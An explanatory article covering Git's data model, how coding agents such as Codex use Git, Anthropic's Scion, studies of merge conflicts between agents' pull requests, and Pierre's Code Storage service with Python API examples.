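# Pierre's Code Storage and Git infrastructure for Codex coding agents

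## What are Git, Codex and Code Storage?

Code Storage is a cloud service from the Pierre Computer Company, a small maker of developer tools. It lets other companies' software store code and its history in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to acquire Pierre and would work to bring Code Storage's features into Codex, its coding agent. Regulators still have to approve the deal, and the two companies remain separate until it closes.

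Git is a version control system, a program that records successive states of a set of files so that people can return to any earlier state, compare states, and combine work done separately. Linus Torvalds wrote it for the developers of the Linux kernel. A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. How well Git suits AI agents depends a good deal on how it stores that history, which a project of two files can illustrate.

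### What a commit contains

Suppose a programmer has a folder containing `README.md`, which describes the project, and `hello.py`, which prints a greeting. When she saves her first snapshot, called a commit, Git writes four objects to disk. Two are blobs, which hold the contents of the files but not the filenames. The third is a tree, Git's version of a directory, which lists each filename beside the ID of the matching blob. The fourth is the commit, which holds the ID of the tree, the names of an author and a committer with the times, and a message explaining the change. Later commits also hold the ID of a parent, the previous commit, but a first commit has no parent.

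To make an object's ID, Git puts a short header with the object's type and size in front of the contents and runs the result through SHA-1, according to Git's documentation. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-1 fingerprints are 40 characters long. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and different data will practically never share one by accident. So if a file is the same in two commits, its blob has the same ID in both, and Git keeps one copy. Git's reference manual gives the example of a commit that changes two files in a repository of 1,000. Git creates two new blobs and points to the existing ones for the other 998 files.

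The fingerprints also form a chain, because each commit's ID depends on its tree and its parent's ID, back to the first commit. Altering an old version of a file therefore changes the ID of every commit from that point on. Even the command for "amending" a commit leaves the old object unchanged and writes a new one with the same parent. The author field is weaker evidence, because Git copies the name and email address from the machine's settings, which may not identify the person or program that wrote the code.

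Forty-character IDs are hard to remember, so Git has refs, names that point to commits. A branch is a ref that moves forward as work is added. According to Git's manual, it holds only the ID of the latest commit on the branch. To list the history, Git starts from that commit and follows the parents back. The programmer's first commit is on a branch named `main`.

### Branching and merging

To change the greeting without affecting `main`, she creates a second branch, `greeting`. Git writes one new ref, pointing to the same commit as `main`, and copies no files. When she edits `hello.py` and commits, Git stores one new blob for the edited file, one new tree and one new commit, and moves `greeting` to that commit. The new tree lists the old blob for `README.md`, which hasn't changed.

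If she asks what the commit changed, Git shows a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions. Git doesn't store diffs but works them out on request by comparing a commit with its parent, skipping files whose IDs match.

Merging brings the work back into `main`. If nobody has changed `main` in the meantime, Git moves the `main` ref up to the newer commit, which Git's *Basic Branching and Merging* calls a "fast-forward". More often, a colleague has committed something else to `main` first, say a correction to `README.md`. The two branches have then diverged, and Git performs a three-way merge. It compares the latest snapshot on each branch with their common ancestor, here the first commit. Since only one side changed each file, Git takes the new `README.md` from `main` and the new `hello.py` from `greeting`, writes a tree that lists both, and adds a merge commit with two parents.

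| Step | New objects | `main` points to | `greeting` points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commit | 2 blobs, 1 tree, 1 commit | first commit | (does not exist) |
| Create the branch | none | first commit | first commit |
| Edit `hello.py` on `greeting` | 1 blob, 1 tree, 1 commit | first commit | greeting commit |
| Colleague edits `README.md` on `main` | 1 blob, 1 tree, 1 commit | README commit | greeting commit |
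| Merge `greeting` into `main` | 1 tree, 1 commit | merge commit | greeting commit |

The merge needs no new blobs, because both edited files are already in the repository.

If both people had rewritten the same line of `hello.py`, Git would have stopped the merge, written both versions into the file between markers, and made no merge commit until someone resolved the conflict. Git compares only text, so it can miss changes that are incompatible in other ways. If one branch renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git will merge the two without reporting a conflict, and the program will fail when it runs.

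Git may delete objects that no ref leads to, directly or through a chain of parents, which matters for anyone who creates and discards many branches. If the programmer deletes `greeting` before merging it, no ref leads to her commit, so Git may delete it. She can usually find the commit for a while through the reflog, a log of where refs used to point, but each copy of a repository keeps its own reflog and does not share it with a server.

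### Packfiles

Git at first stores a complete new copy of every changed file, which wastes space. In an example from *Packfiles*, a chapter of the book on Git's website, a single line is added to a 22,044-byte source file, and Git stores a second complete blob of 22,054 bytes. The disk then holds two nearly identical objects, each about 7 kilobytes after compression.

Git solves this with the packfile, a single compressed file that stores many objects together. Git looks for files with similar names and sizes, keeps one version whole, and stores the others as deltas, which are short instructions for rebuilding one version from another. In the chapter's example, packing reduces about 15 kilobytes of objects to 7. Git keeps the newer version of the source file whole and stores the older one as a nine-byte delta, because people most often want quick access to the latest version. Git packs objects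 when too many separate ones have accumulated, when a user runs the cleanup command, and when a user sends work to a server.

### Why a distributed tool has a center

Git is distributed, meaning every working copy is a full repository with the entire history. Copying a repository from a server for the first time is called cloning. In an example from the Git book's chapter *Working with Remotes*, cloning a small project downloads 1,857 objects, about 374 kilobytes in total, and Git records the server under the default name `origin`. Fetching later downloads whatever has been added to the server since. It doesn't change the user's own branches, but updates separate refs, such as `origin/main`, that record where the server's branches stood at the last contact. The user decides when to merge.

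A push sends new commits to the server. In *Git at any scale*, an essay from Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, Vicent Martí divides a push into a packfile with the new objects and a request to move one or more refs on the server to point to the new commits. Once the packfile arrives, the commits are on the server's disk, but nobody who fetches will see them until the refs move. A server can therefore receive a large packfile slowly and then publish the commits in a separate, very small operation.

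Git's *Distributed* page points out that any user's clone could replace the main server after a crash, so in principle no copy outranks another, but almost every team treats one copy as authoritative. `main` can point to different commits in two clones, and Git's data model has no rule for choosing between them. A shared server settles this by rejecting some pushes. Git's *Distributed Workflows* gives the example of two developers, John and Jessica, who start work at the same time. John pushes first, and the server then rejects Jessica's push because it would drop his commit from the branch. She has to fetch and merge his work before trying again.

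Martí goes further and calls Git's distributed nature more of a hindrance than an advantage today. The Linux kernel was unusual in having many maintainers for many subsystems, and the average company isn't structured that way. Martí builds Git servers for a living, so he has reason to stress their importance, but Git's own site supports the narrower point that a centralized workflow is "very common". The distributed design still lets people work offline and push when they are ready.

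A Git host is a service that keeps the shared copy of a repository and handles clones, fetches and pushes. The best known is GitHub, founded in 2008. A host can store its data internally in any format, but it must accept and send packfiles, the format Git programs use to exchange objects. Code Storage is also a Git host, but it was built for software to operate, while GitHub developed around human users.

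Hosts also add features that Git lacks, most importantly the pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page for review and discussion. In the example above, the programmer would push `greeting` to the host and open a pull request against `main`. Her colleague would read the diff on that page, perhaps ask for a change, and approve the pull request, and the host would then merge the branch. The host stores the discussion in its own database, so a clone copies the commits but not the discussion. This is one reason that moving a project to another host takes more than a push.

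### Codex

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. It differs from a chatbot that writes code because it runs commands. An agent fixing a bug can find the relevant file, change it, run the tests, read the error message and try again, without anyone copying text back and forth.

OpenAI launched the Codex coding agent in May 2025, reusing the name of one of its earlier models. The programmer Simon Willison described the first version in *OpenAI Codex* (2025) on its release day. The user typed a request, and the agent worked in its own cloud environment and returned a diff after eight to ten minutes. Codex cloned a read-only copy of the repository to answer questions about the code, and set up a full environment for changes so that it could run and test what it wrote.

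By late 2026, OpenAI's coding agent *Codex* is available in several forms. Its documentation lists an app, a command-line program, an extension for code editors, and cloud tasks, along with automations that run recurring jobs on a schedule. When the desktop app launched in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that its more intuitive design might attract users beyond the software engineers who had been Codex's main users. Codex seems to have reached a wider group since then, though the app may not be the reason. In June, OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users, up 400% from earlier in the year, and said that they used Codex for research and analysis as well as for building software. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people have Codex write code into a repository.

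When the agent runs in the terminal or editor, it works on the user's own machine, usually in a clone the user already has, and its edits appear among their files. A cloud task runs in a sandbox, an isolated and usually temporary environment, inside containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI describes two layers of control for both settings. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it may write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask a person first.

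Cloud tasks rely on Git the most. The agent starts from a copy of the repository, and the user may be doing something else while it works, so the result has to come back in a form that someone can inspect later. According to *How to Use OpenAI Codex*, a guide from the online coding school Scrimba, Codex returns it as a pull request. The guide also lists GitHub as a place to assign work, where a user can tag Codex in an existing pull request.

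The Codex app already uses two of Pierre's open-source libraries. Trees displays the list of files when a user browses a project, and Diffs shows the changed lines when the user looks over a change.

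## Why is Git useful to AI agents, and where does it hold them back?

Git's main advantage for agents is that models have already been trained on it. *Artifacts*, Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock's introduction to a Git service from the cloud company Cloudflare, argues that Git is so common in most models' training data that agents can use it without instruction, even in awkward cases. A company that uses Git can therefore give an agent a web address and an access token, without the special program or written guidance that a new protocol would require.

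Cloudflare sells a Git service and offers no measurements. A model that has seen many Git commands also won't necessarily use them carefully. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, an essay on two companies' alternatives to Git, the engineer who blogs as typesanitizer describes building safeguards at the data company Databricks to stop agents from leaving repositories in states that make Git extremely slow. Pruss and Dodd (2026) add in *Will agents like Git any more than we do?* that Git has always left some of its complexity, including merge conflicts, for its human users to handle. Their investment firm has a stake in another source control company.

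Branches are useful regardless of what a model has learned. An agent can attempt a fix on its own branch, and if the fix fails, the user can delete the branch and `main` is unchanged. Several agents can also attempt the same fix on separate branches, and the user can compare the diffs and merge the best one. Commits let an agent undo steps within an attempt. If the tests passed after the sixth commit and fail after the seventh, the agent can return to the sixth. But Git restores only files, so it can't undo an email or a change to a live database.

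Creating Git branches does not settle which agent works on what. *ParallelPilot*, a 2026 study of 14 developers who ran coding agents in parallel, reports that 11 divided the code and the tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One developer also gave each session its own branch and worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository. Another used one branch at a time because working with several became too confusing, and a third accepted the overlap and resolved conflicts afterwards.

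### Keeping prompts, sessions and settings in Git

Git can store any file, and its tools for reading code history also work on other text. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) had an agent convert Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude models, into separate files with a commit for each revision. Git's `log` then lists the revisions, `diff` shows what changed between them, and `blame` shows which commit last changed each line. Willison also had the agent set the commit dates to match the prompts' history. Because Git allows this, a commit's date is no more reliable as evidence than its author's name.

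Cloudflare goes further by giving each session of its internal agents its own repository, which holds the agent's files and the conversation history. According to Mulroy and colleagues, a coworker can return to an earlier point in both, or copy the session from that point and continue it differently, even if the agent never committed anything to the project's own repository. Cloudflare also avoids keeping a disk for every idle sandbox. The same approach works for an agent's memory, the notes it saves for later sessions. If a note is wrong, a user can find out when the agent wrote it and restore the earlier version. Other teams have asked Cloudflare about storing each customer's product settings this way, so that they can reverse a bad change.

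Git's history makes it hard to remove sensitive data from saved conversations. A conversation may contain a password or a customer's personal data, and deleting the file in a new commit leaves it in the older commits. Removing it from those means replacing them and every later commit, and existing clones still hold the original.

### What critics object to

Much of the criticism of Git comes from companies that sell alternatives, but their objections are specific enough to check. Some concern Git's data model (its objects and refs), some concern how servers deliver the data, and one concerns a practice that isn't part of Git.

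Lee Faus runs Atomic Software, which makes a version control system for agents. In an interview for All Things Open's *What version control looks like when AI agents write the code*, Faus argues that merge requests (also called pull requests) stop working when a thousand engineers each start a hundred agents. Agents write the code in moments, he argues, so the bottleneck becomes review, where someone has to check that the code does what was asked. Faus may well be right about the bottleneck, but replacing Git wouldn't remove it, because the team would still have to check the code. A team could also stop using pull requests without giving up Git.

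The size of clones is a stronger complaint. Diversion's *Version Control for an Agentic World*, from another vendor, objects to copying the full history into every working copy when a team may want 30 of them for agents' experiments. On a single machine, Git's worktrees avoid most of the duplication, but agents in separate sandboxes each need their own copy, and the history only grows. Mulroy and colleagues give the example of a popular web framework whose 2.4-gigabyte repository takes close to two minutes to clone. Saving 100 seconds on each of 10,000 sandbox jobs a month would free about 278 hours of computer time. (Their post says 2,778, which is ten times too many.)

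Git already offers shallow and blobless clones as partial remedies. A shallow clone leaves out older commits, although agents find that history useful. A blobless clone downloads commits and trees first and fetches file contents later. Both use ordinary Git objects, so the complaint is about how servers and clients transfer data, not what a commit contains.

Critics say that Git's data model doesn't record why code changed. Zed, which makes a code editor, argues in *Software Is Made Between Commits* that the conversation that produces the code is becoming the true source of the software, and that Git's separate commits were never designed to hold it. An agent may discuss a task with a user for an hour, try two approaches and discard one. The commit then holds the final files and a short message. A programmer who wants to know a year later why the agent rejected the other approach will probably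 not find out from Git.

Git can store some of this. Its notes feature attaches text to an existing commit without changing the commit's ID, and Cloudflare's service supports notes for storing prompts and recording which agent did the work. But someone still has to save the conversation, and an edit that the agent made and undid between two commits leaves no commit to attach a note to. Zed's alternative, DeltaDB, records those edits too. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes DeltaDB as a layer that starts from a Git commit and links back to Git's history.

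### How often do agents' branches conflict?

Parallel branches can also conflict, and three studies from 2026 measured how often. Each replayed merges of pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub and counted the cases in which Git could not combine the text.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started with 932,791 pull requests from five agents, including Codex, and kept the 142,652 that had not been merged. They could simulate merging 107,026 of these into their target branches, and 27.67% conflicted. Conflicts were more common in larger pull requests. The rate was about 10% in the group with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25, then leveled off at about a third. Codex's rate was about 32% and GitHub Copilot's about 15%, but these rates are unadjusted, and the agents may have worked on very different projects.

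The overall conflict rate is probably higher than the rate for agents' pull requests in general. The sample leaves out the 85% that projects had merged, and it includes some that people abandoned because of a conflict and open ones that had gone stale as the target branch changed. But some merged pull requests will have had conflicts that somebody fixed, which the study could not count.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, asked instead how often two agent-written pull requests conflict. Their data covers 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. They drew one such pair from each of 747 repositories, so that a few busy projects could not dominate, and could merge 716 of the pairs. In about 42% of the conflicts, the problem was something other than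 competing edits to the same lines, usually that one branch had changed a file the other deleted, or that both had created a file with the same name and different contents.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, adds a larger replay of pairs that had edited at least one source file in common.

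| Study | What the researchers merged | Merges tested | Share with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | An unmerged pull request and its target branch | 107,026 | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two pull requests from the same agent | 601 | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two pull requests from different agents | 115 | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Two pull requests that shared a source file, both later merged | 5,936 | 21.1% |

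The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% may not mean that agents from different companies work badly together. In a follow-up on the 60 repositories where the team could test both kinds of pair, 17 same-agent pairs and 26 mixed pairs conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Subramanian and colleagues therefore do not claim that mixing agents causes conflicts.

They also found that giving agents separate files does not prevent every conflict. In 79 of 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files. These conflicts probably arose because the branches started from different commits. Suppose one agent branches from `main` on Monday and edits `hello.py`. A colleague's change to `hello.py` reaches `main` on Tuesday, and a second agent branches on Wednesday and edits only `README.md`. When Git merges the two branches, it compares both with Monday's commit,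 finds the colleague's change on the second branch, and may report a conflict in a file that the second agent never touched. The team rebuilt 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. Some of these conflicts may therefore have little to do with the second agent's work, because the first branch was already out of date.

Conflicts are quick to find but harder to resolve. The replays took a median of 0.02 seconds, and the team advises testing every pair when merges are that quick. In a pilot with 1,469 conflicting passages, keeping the later pull request's version matched what the project eventually did in about half of them. For 23.8% of the passages, the right answer was neither side's version nor both together.

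Models can help with those. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel and then combined their changes in different ways. Across eight sets of results, using a model to reconcile the changes gave a higher pass rate than Git's merge in seven and the same rate in one. The gain was never more than 8 percentage points, and in half of the sets the pass rate stayed at 26% or below with every method, so combining the text was evidently not the pair's main difficulty.

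None of these studies compares agents with people under the same conditions. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, so conflicts are not new. The replay studies miss changes that merge cleanly but then fail to run, and their pull requests date mostly from 2025, when agents were weaker. Replacing Git would not eliminate conflicts, because two agents can make incompatible changes to the same code in any system.

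### Scion, Anthropic's replacement for Git

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the clearest case of a company giving up Git because of agents. Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had moved its monorepo, the single repository that holds most of its code, to an in-house system called Scion. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, suspects that the stronger Claude models of that period were a key factor.

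Checkouts, which put a version of the files on a machine, added to the load from merges. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes the company's figures of almost 100 gigabytes of history on the main branch, over 25 gigabytes for a compressed working copy, and about 25 million checkouts a day for automated builds and tests. The checkout figure excludes agents' sandboxes. If every checkout had downloaded all 25 gigabytes, the traffic would have exceeded 600 petabytes a day.

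Anthropic avoided moving that much by using the standard remedies: shallow clones, saved snapshots of the repository, and, at the peak, several hundred mirrors (internal servers that each kept a copy). Park (2026), in *Anthropic Scion*, a summary for a Korean programming forum, explains that these stopped being enough because each snapshot fell further behind `main` as the company merged faster, and because commands that depend on history were hard to support in partial clones.

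Scion's designers dropped Git's full local copies because agents are always online and don't need them. In Scion, the server creates commits, merges branches and handles history queries, while the client keeps a limited cache and the files it needs. No single server holds the whole repository, and there are no packfiles to maintain. But Scion gives up what InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) calls "offline independence". A Scion engineer quoted by Willison said offline work wasn't important because Claude is by far the heaviest user.

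Scion also changes the data model. It replaces the commit, which has a tree of the complete snapshot, with a changeset that lists only the files that differ from its first parent, with pointers to their contents. This suits a busy `main`, because the server can place a change on top of newer work without building new trees for it. But comparing two distant versions could require reading every changeset between them, whereas Git would compare two trees. Scion therefore builds indexes, which Anthropic calls "derived data", for questions such as who last edited a line. It computes each changeset's entry from its parents' entries, so it doesn't have to go back through the whole history each time. Scion also supports refs, but Anthropic discourages branches other than `main` and release branches, because every server has to agree on where a ref points.

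Anthropic reports that Scion needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the mirrors did, and that checkouts for tests and research take seconds instead of minutes. Automated builds and tests alone gained 25% in processor capacity. A team of seven built Scion and a new code review tool, Antique, and completed the move in five months. Newman compares this with a similar project at Google, which took over four years but had a harder task. Scion stores its files and records in existing cloud storage and database services, so the team did not have to build its own.

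### How much of Scion is new?

The design looked familiar to Rain Paharia, who had led the work on the data model of Mononoke, Meta's source control server, in 2018. The day after the announcement, Paharia published *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* on the blog sunshowers (2026). The post compares Anthropic's explanation of derived data with Paharia's 2022 explanation of Mononoke, which uses the same term for the same idea. A second post, *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (2026), does the same for changesets and alleges that the copying was deliberate, citing private confirmation and an overlap in staff. Paharia objects to the lack of credit rather than the reuse, and in the second post calls the five-month rebuild "quite an achievement". Anthropic had acknowledged lessons from Google's and Meta's systems in general terms, and on 15 October, according to Park,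 it added a footnote naming Mononoke and its data model.

typesanitizer is more interested in what was new than in who deserved credit, and finds much of the design either obvious to specialists or copied. No huge monorepo that the engineer knows of treats clients and servers as equals, even when it runs on Git. In Nesbitt's summary, the essay also traces server-side history queries and access rules for individual directories to Mononoke, Google's Piper or the commercial system Perforce. Scion is therefore weak evidence that agents need a new kind of version control. Google and Meta outgrew the standard tools with human programmers, and agents seem to have brought Anthropic to the same point within months.

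The essay's doubts about Anthropic's mirrors are more relevant to the performance claims. Databricks has 20 to 50 gigabytes of history on its main branch and serves its automated tests from fewer than 10 mirrors, plus reference copies that it refreshes every two hours. Anthropic ran several hundred mirrors, though its repository is at least twice as large and it may serve far more checkouts. Still, the 200-fold saving is relative to Anthropic's own mirrors, and it would have been smaller relative to a leaner Git setup.

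Anthropic has not released Scion and says that it isn't a general replacement for Git. It suggests that Git's developers could adopt some of the ideas, such as letting programs query history on the server without a local copy. Park points to gitai, an open-source project that implements Scion's design on top of a Git server. For its own monorepo, OpenAI instead kept Git's data model and replaced the server. According to Nesbitt, all development there now runs on Pando, a new server that still stores Git repositories.

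## What does Code Storage let a program do?

Pierre's founders, Jacob Thornton and Ian Ownbey, first tried to build a rival to GitHub. Thornton had co-created Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and had been an early employee at Twitter and Coinbase. Y Combinator's *Pierre*, a profile on the startup investor's website, describes a plan to rebuild code hosting, code review and automated builds for small teams that work with AI. Thornton later explained in an online discussion with other programmers why the plan was so broad. Most of Pierre's competitors in code review had built on top of GitHub, but he thought that a real rival also needed its own storage, and that storage protected GitHub most.

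Pierre spent about a year on prototypes, raised money and began building in earnest. About a year and a half into the work, people at other companies started asking how it was scaling Git. A few months later, Pierre was running separate groups of servers for several companies whose products generate code. These companies needed somewhere to store the code but didn't need another GitHub.

Pierre announced Code Storage as a product on 14 October 2025. Pierre Computer Company's *INTRODUCING CODE.STORAGE* (2025) lists the complaints the company kept hearing. Some teams saved snapshots of generated code in object storage, a cheap kind of cloud storage for individual files, and rebuilt parts of Git in a database to track versions. Others synchronized their projects with GitHub, which was complicated, and feared that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, would cut off programs' access. The list comes from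 a vendor, but the first complaint is easy to believe, because a company that stores every version of a customer's website as loose files has to write its own tools for comparing versions, undoing changes and combining edits, all of which Git already has.

### Building a website, call by call

Suppose a bakery owner asks an app builder, a product that turns written requests into working software, for a website. The builder's AI model writes the pages, and the builder's server has to save them. The builder's programmers first add Pierre's library to the server's code. According to Code Storage's *Quickstart*, the library comes in TypeScript, Python and Go versions and needs only the name of the customer's organization and a private key from Pierre's dashboard. Programs can also use a command-line tool, plain web requests or Git itself, according to Code Storage's *Introduction*.

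The calls below follow the Python library that Pierre published in 2026. Newer documentation renames some of them, but the steps are the same. The server starts by creating a repository and asking for its address:

```python
storage = GitStorage({"name": "app-builder", "key": private_key})
repo = await storage.create_repo(id="bakery-site")
url = await repo.get_remote_url(ttl=3600)
```

The address has the form `https://t:JWT@app-builder.code.storage/bakery-site.git`, where `JWT` is a placeholder for a signed token that specifies what its holder may do and until when. Here `ttl=3600` makes the token expire after one hour instead of the default one year. The library signs the token with the builder's key, so the bakery owner doesn't need an account with Pierre. The server can pass the address to an agent in a sandbox, and the agent can clone the repository and push to it with ordinary Git commands.

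For a small website the server may not need Git at all. It can send the files directly and ask for a commit:

```python
first = await (
    repo.create_commit(
        target_branch="main",
        commit_message="Create the bakery's website",
        author={"name": "Site agent", "email": "agent@example.com"},
    )
    .add_file_from_string("src/index.html", home_page)
    .add_file_from_string("src/hours.html", hours_page)
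    .send()
)
```

With this call, Code Storage creates the blobs, trees and commit and points `main` to the new commit. The server doesn't have to clone the repository to a disk, write the files there, commit them with Git and push. The reply contains the new commit's ID and the IDs that `main` pointed to before and after. For a new branch, the "before" ID is all zeros.

The next day the owner asks for longer Saturday hours. The server can find the right page by searching the repository, and then read it, without downloading anything else:

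```python
found = await repo.grep(pattern="Saturday", ref="main", paths=["src/"])
page = await repo.get_file_stream(path="src/hours.html", ref="main")
```

The model rewrites the page, and the server saves it with a second `create_commit` call. This time the server can add `expected_head_sha=first["commit_sha"]`, so that Code Storage makes the commit only if `main` still points to the first commit. If the owner's business partner has changed the site from another computer in the meantime, the call fails. The server can then read the newer version and try again, much as Jessica had to fetch John's work before she could push.

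Models often produce a diff instead of a whole new file. Code Storage can apply one directly and make a commit from it, and it returns an error if the diff does not fit the current files. To show the owner what changed, the server requests a diff in the other direction:

```python
diff = await repo.get_commit_diff(sha=second["commit_sha"])
```

The reply lists the changed files and some statistics, which the builder can display in any format. Pierre's Diffs library can turn such data into a readable page. According to OpenAI, the small team that built an editor into Diffs also designed Code Storage's interface, which may be why the two work well together.

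The owner decides that the old hours were better after all, so the server restores the first version:

```python
await repo.restore_commit(
    target_branch="main",
    target_commit_sha=first["commit_sha"],
    commit_message="Bring back the original hours",
    author={"name": "Site agent", "email": "agent@example.com"},
)
```

According to the documentation for Code Storage's *restoreCommit()*, the call creates a new commit that rolls the branch back. The rejected version should therefore stay in the history, so the owner can change her mind again. The call also accepts an expected commit ID, which prevents a restore from wiping out a change that arrived a moment earlier, according to Code Storage's options reference.

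In these steps the builder's server never holds a copy of the repository. This suits a product that makes many small edits for many users, but works less well for an agent that has to install packages and run tests, because those programs need files on a disk. Such an agent can clone the repository as usual, or the builder can download a compressed archive of the current files without their history. The builder can also exclude chosen folders, and files above a certain size, from the archive. This partly addresses the complaint about oversized clones, though an agent working from an archive can't look up the reason for an earlier change.

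Pierre added much of this after the launch. Pierre Computer Company's *CHANGELOG* lists the web request for creating commits in November 2025, search in January 2026, and merging in April. Before April, a customer that wanted to merge two branches presumably had to clone the repository and merge them with Git.

### Forks, imports and synchronization

A fork is a new repository made by copying an existing one. An app builder could keep one template with a working page layout and fork it for every new customer, so its model doesn't have to write the same files again. Code Storage's guide to forking also suggests giving each agent its own fork to work in, or making a fork as a backup before a risky change. The copy includes all branches and the history up to the chosen point, but it keeps no link to the original. If the builder later fixes a security flaw in its template, it has to update each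 existing customer's site separately, so it needs its own list of which sites came from the template.

A program can import a project that already exists elsewhere by pushing the whole repository to a special import address. Code Storage immediately moves it into cold storage, a cheaper tier for code that nobody is using. A company can then bring over years of old customer projects without paying the higher price for ones that may never be opened again.

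Some customers also want their code on GitHub. A programmer hired by the bakery might prefer to work there, for example. Code Storage's *GitHub Sync* describes a lasting link between the two copies, with GitHub's as the authoritative one. When an agent pushes to Code Storage, the service forwards the push to GitHub and then copies the result back to its own servers in the background. Clones and fetches come from Code Storage. They can be slightly out of date after someone pushes directly to GitHub, so a program that needs the latest version should wait for a message that synchronization has finished. During the first synchronization, requests for the repository fail with an error, and the program has to keep retrying.

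Code Storage keeps ephemeral branches, which are disposable, apart from the normal ones and doesn't copy them to GitHub, so an agent can save dozens of half-finished states without filling the programmer's GitHub page with them. A customer who synchronizes with GitHub still depends on it. Every normal push goes to GitHub first, so losing access would presumably stop those pushes, which is close to what some of Pierre's customers said they feared from Microsoft. A customer with a public GitHub repository can instead choose a simpler mode that imports the code once and keeps no link to GitHub.

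Code Storage also synchronizes with GitLab, Bitbucket, Codeberg, SourceHut, and Gitea or Forgejo servers. The setup resembles GitHub's, except that the customer stores a password or access token for each repository. According to Code Storage's *Generic Sync*, the newer interface has separate settings for forking a repository, which copies it once, and for linking it to an outside host. The older Python library used one setting, `base_repo`, for both, which made the two easy to confuse.

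### Messages, large files and notes

Code Storage can notify a program of new commits through webhooks, which are messages that one service sends to another's web address when something happens. This is less wasteful than having the program check every few seconds. When an agent pushes a new version of the bakery's site, Code Storage can notify the builder's server, which then rebuilds the preview the owner sees. Code Storage's webhook guide lists messages for pushes and for the start, success and failure of a synchronization. Each message carries a signature, so the receiving server can reject forgeries. Code Storage retries each message separately, so messages can arrive out of order, and a program needs to handle receiving "finished" before "started".

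Websites also contain photographs and videos, which Git handles badly because every clone downloads every old version of them. Git LFS (Large File Storage) is a widely used extension that puts a small text pointer in the commit and stores the file elsewhere. Code Storage serves these files from the same address as the rest of the repository, so customers don't have to set up a second server.

Synchronization with GitHub can leave out large files. If an agent adds a video on an ephemeral branch and the builder then uses Code Storage's interface to promote the branch to a normal one, GitHub receives the pointer but not the video. Anyone who clones the site from GitHub will then be missing the video, although clones from Code Storage will have it. Pushing the video through a normal branch avoids this. The links to hosts other than GitHub don't support large files at all.

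Code Storage also supports Git notes. In Pierre's example, a release program uses a note to mark a commit as approved by quality checks. A builder could also store the bakery owner's original request in a note on the commit made in response. Pierre Computer Company's *Code Storage*, a description of the service written for agents, recommends separate refs for different streams of notes, so the release program and the builder wouldn't have to share one. Programs can also call Git's `blame` through the interface.

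### Why Thornton calls it headless

Thornton calls Code Storage "headless", a common term for software that runs behind a product and has no screens for the product's users. He compares it to Stripe, which processes payments inside other companies' shops. An app builder gets a key and creates a repository for each of its customers, who may never hear of Pierre. Thornton describes GitHub as primarily a social product for people who write code. Code Storage lacks GitHub's user accounts, pages for review and discussion, and automated builds, which compile and test code after each change.

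The app builder has to supply each missing feature itself. The bakery owner signs in to the builder, so the builder has to decide which repositories she may open and issue a token for only those. If it wants her to approve changes before they go live, it has to design a page for that and keep her comments in its own database. For automated builds, it has to connect a webhook to a build service. Most app builders need their own accounts and screens anyway, and GitHub's would get in the way. According to Pierre Computer Company's *Git infrastructure at scale*, a customer can also let people clone repositories from its own domain, such as `git.my-app.com`.

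Customers' staff can also log in to a dashboard, and in February 2026 Pierre added a page where they can browse repositories.

GitHub also lets programs create repositories, and some people in the discussion didn't see why they should pay for something else. One programmer was creating hundreds of repositories a day on GitHub with no problems except occasional outages. Another joked that Pierre was selling `git init --bare`, the command that creates an empty repository for a server. That criticism is fair for a single repository, but Pierre's case depends on customers that create so many that running the servers becomes the hard part.

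### Who uses it and what they store

Lovable, a Swedish company whose users build software by describing it, is the clearest example. Thornton (2026) writes in *How Lovable stores code at scale with Code.Storage* that each Lovable project consists of one or more repositories and that the company creates over 8 million new repositories a week. Lovable had tried other kinds of storage that weren't built for its scale, then moved all its production traffic to Code Storage.

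Poke is a personal assistant that can handle people's email, calendar and reminders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it keeps much more than code in Code Storage. *How Poke stores not just code, but agent memories* (Thornton, 2026) lists the assistant's general memory, its connections to other services, the working files of its sandboxes and the changes that its agents make among the stored items. It also lists "recipes", which are ready-made sets of instructions and connections that users can share. All of these change over time, and someone may need an earlier version. For instance, if a shared recipe stops working after an edit, its creator can compare the two versions and restore the old one.

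Pierre wrote both case studies to attract more customers, so they are better evidence of what the companies store than of how well Code Storage works. Neither describes a failure or what the customer had to build around the service.

Pierre also names as customers Bolt and Anything, which build apps from written requests; Amp, a coding agent; and Parahelp, which makes customer support agents. It says its customers store generated code, memory files, design work, legal documents and other files that change over time, but it doesn't say which customer stores what. Bolt, Anything and Amp probably store code. The legal documents may include software licenses, which Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, gives as an example of what agents can store there alongside their code.

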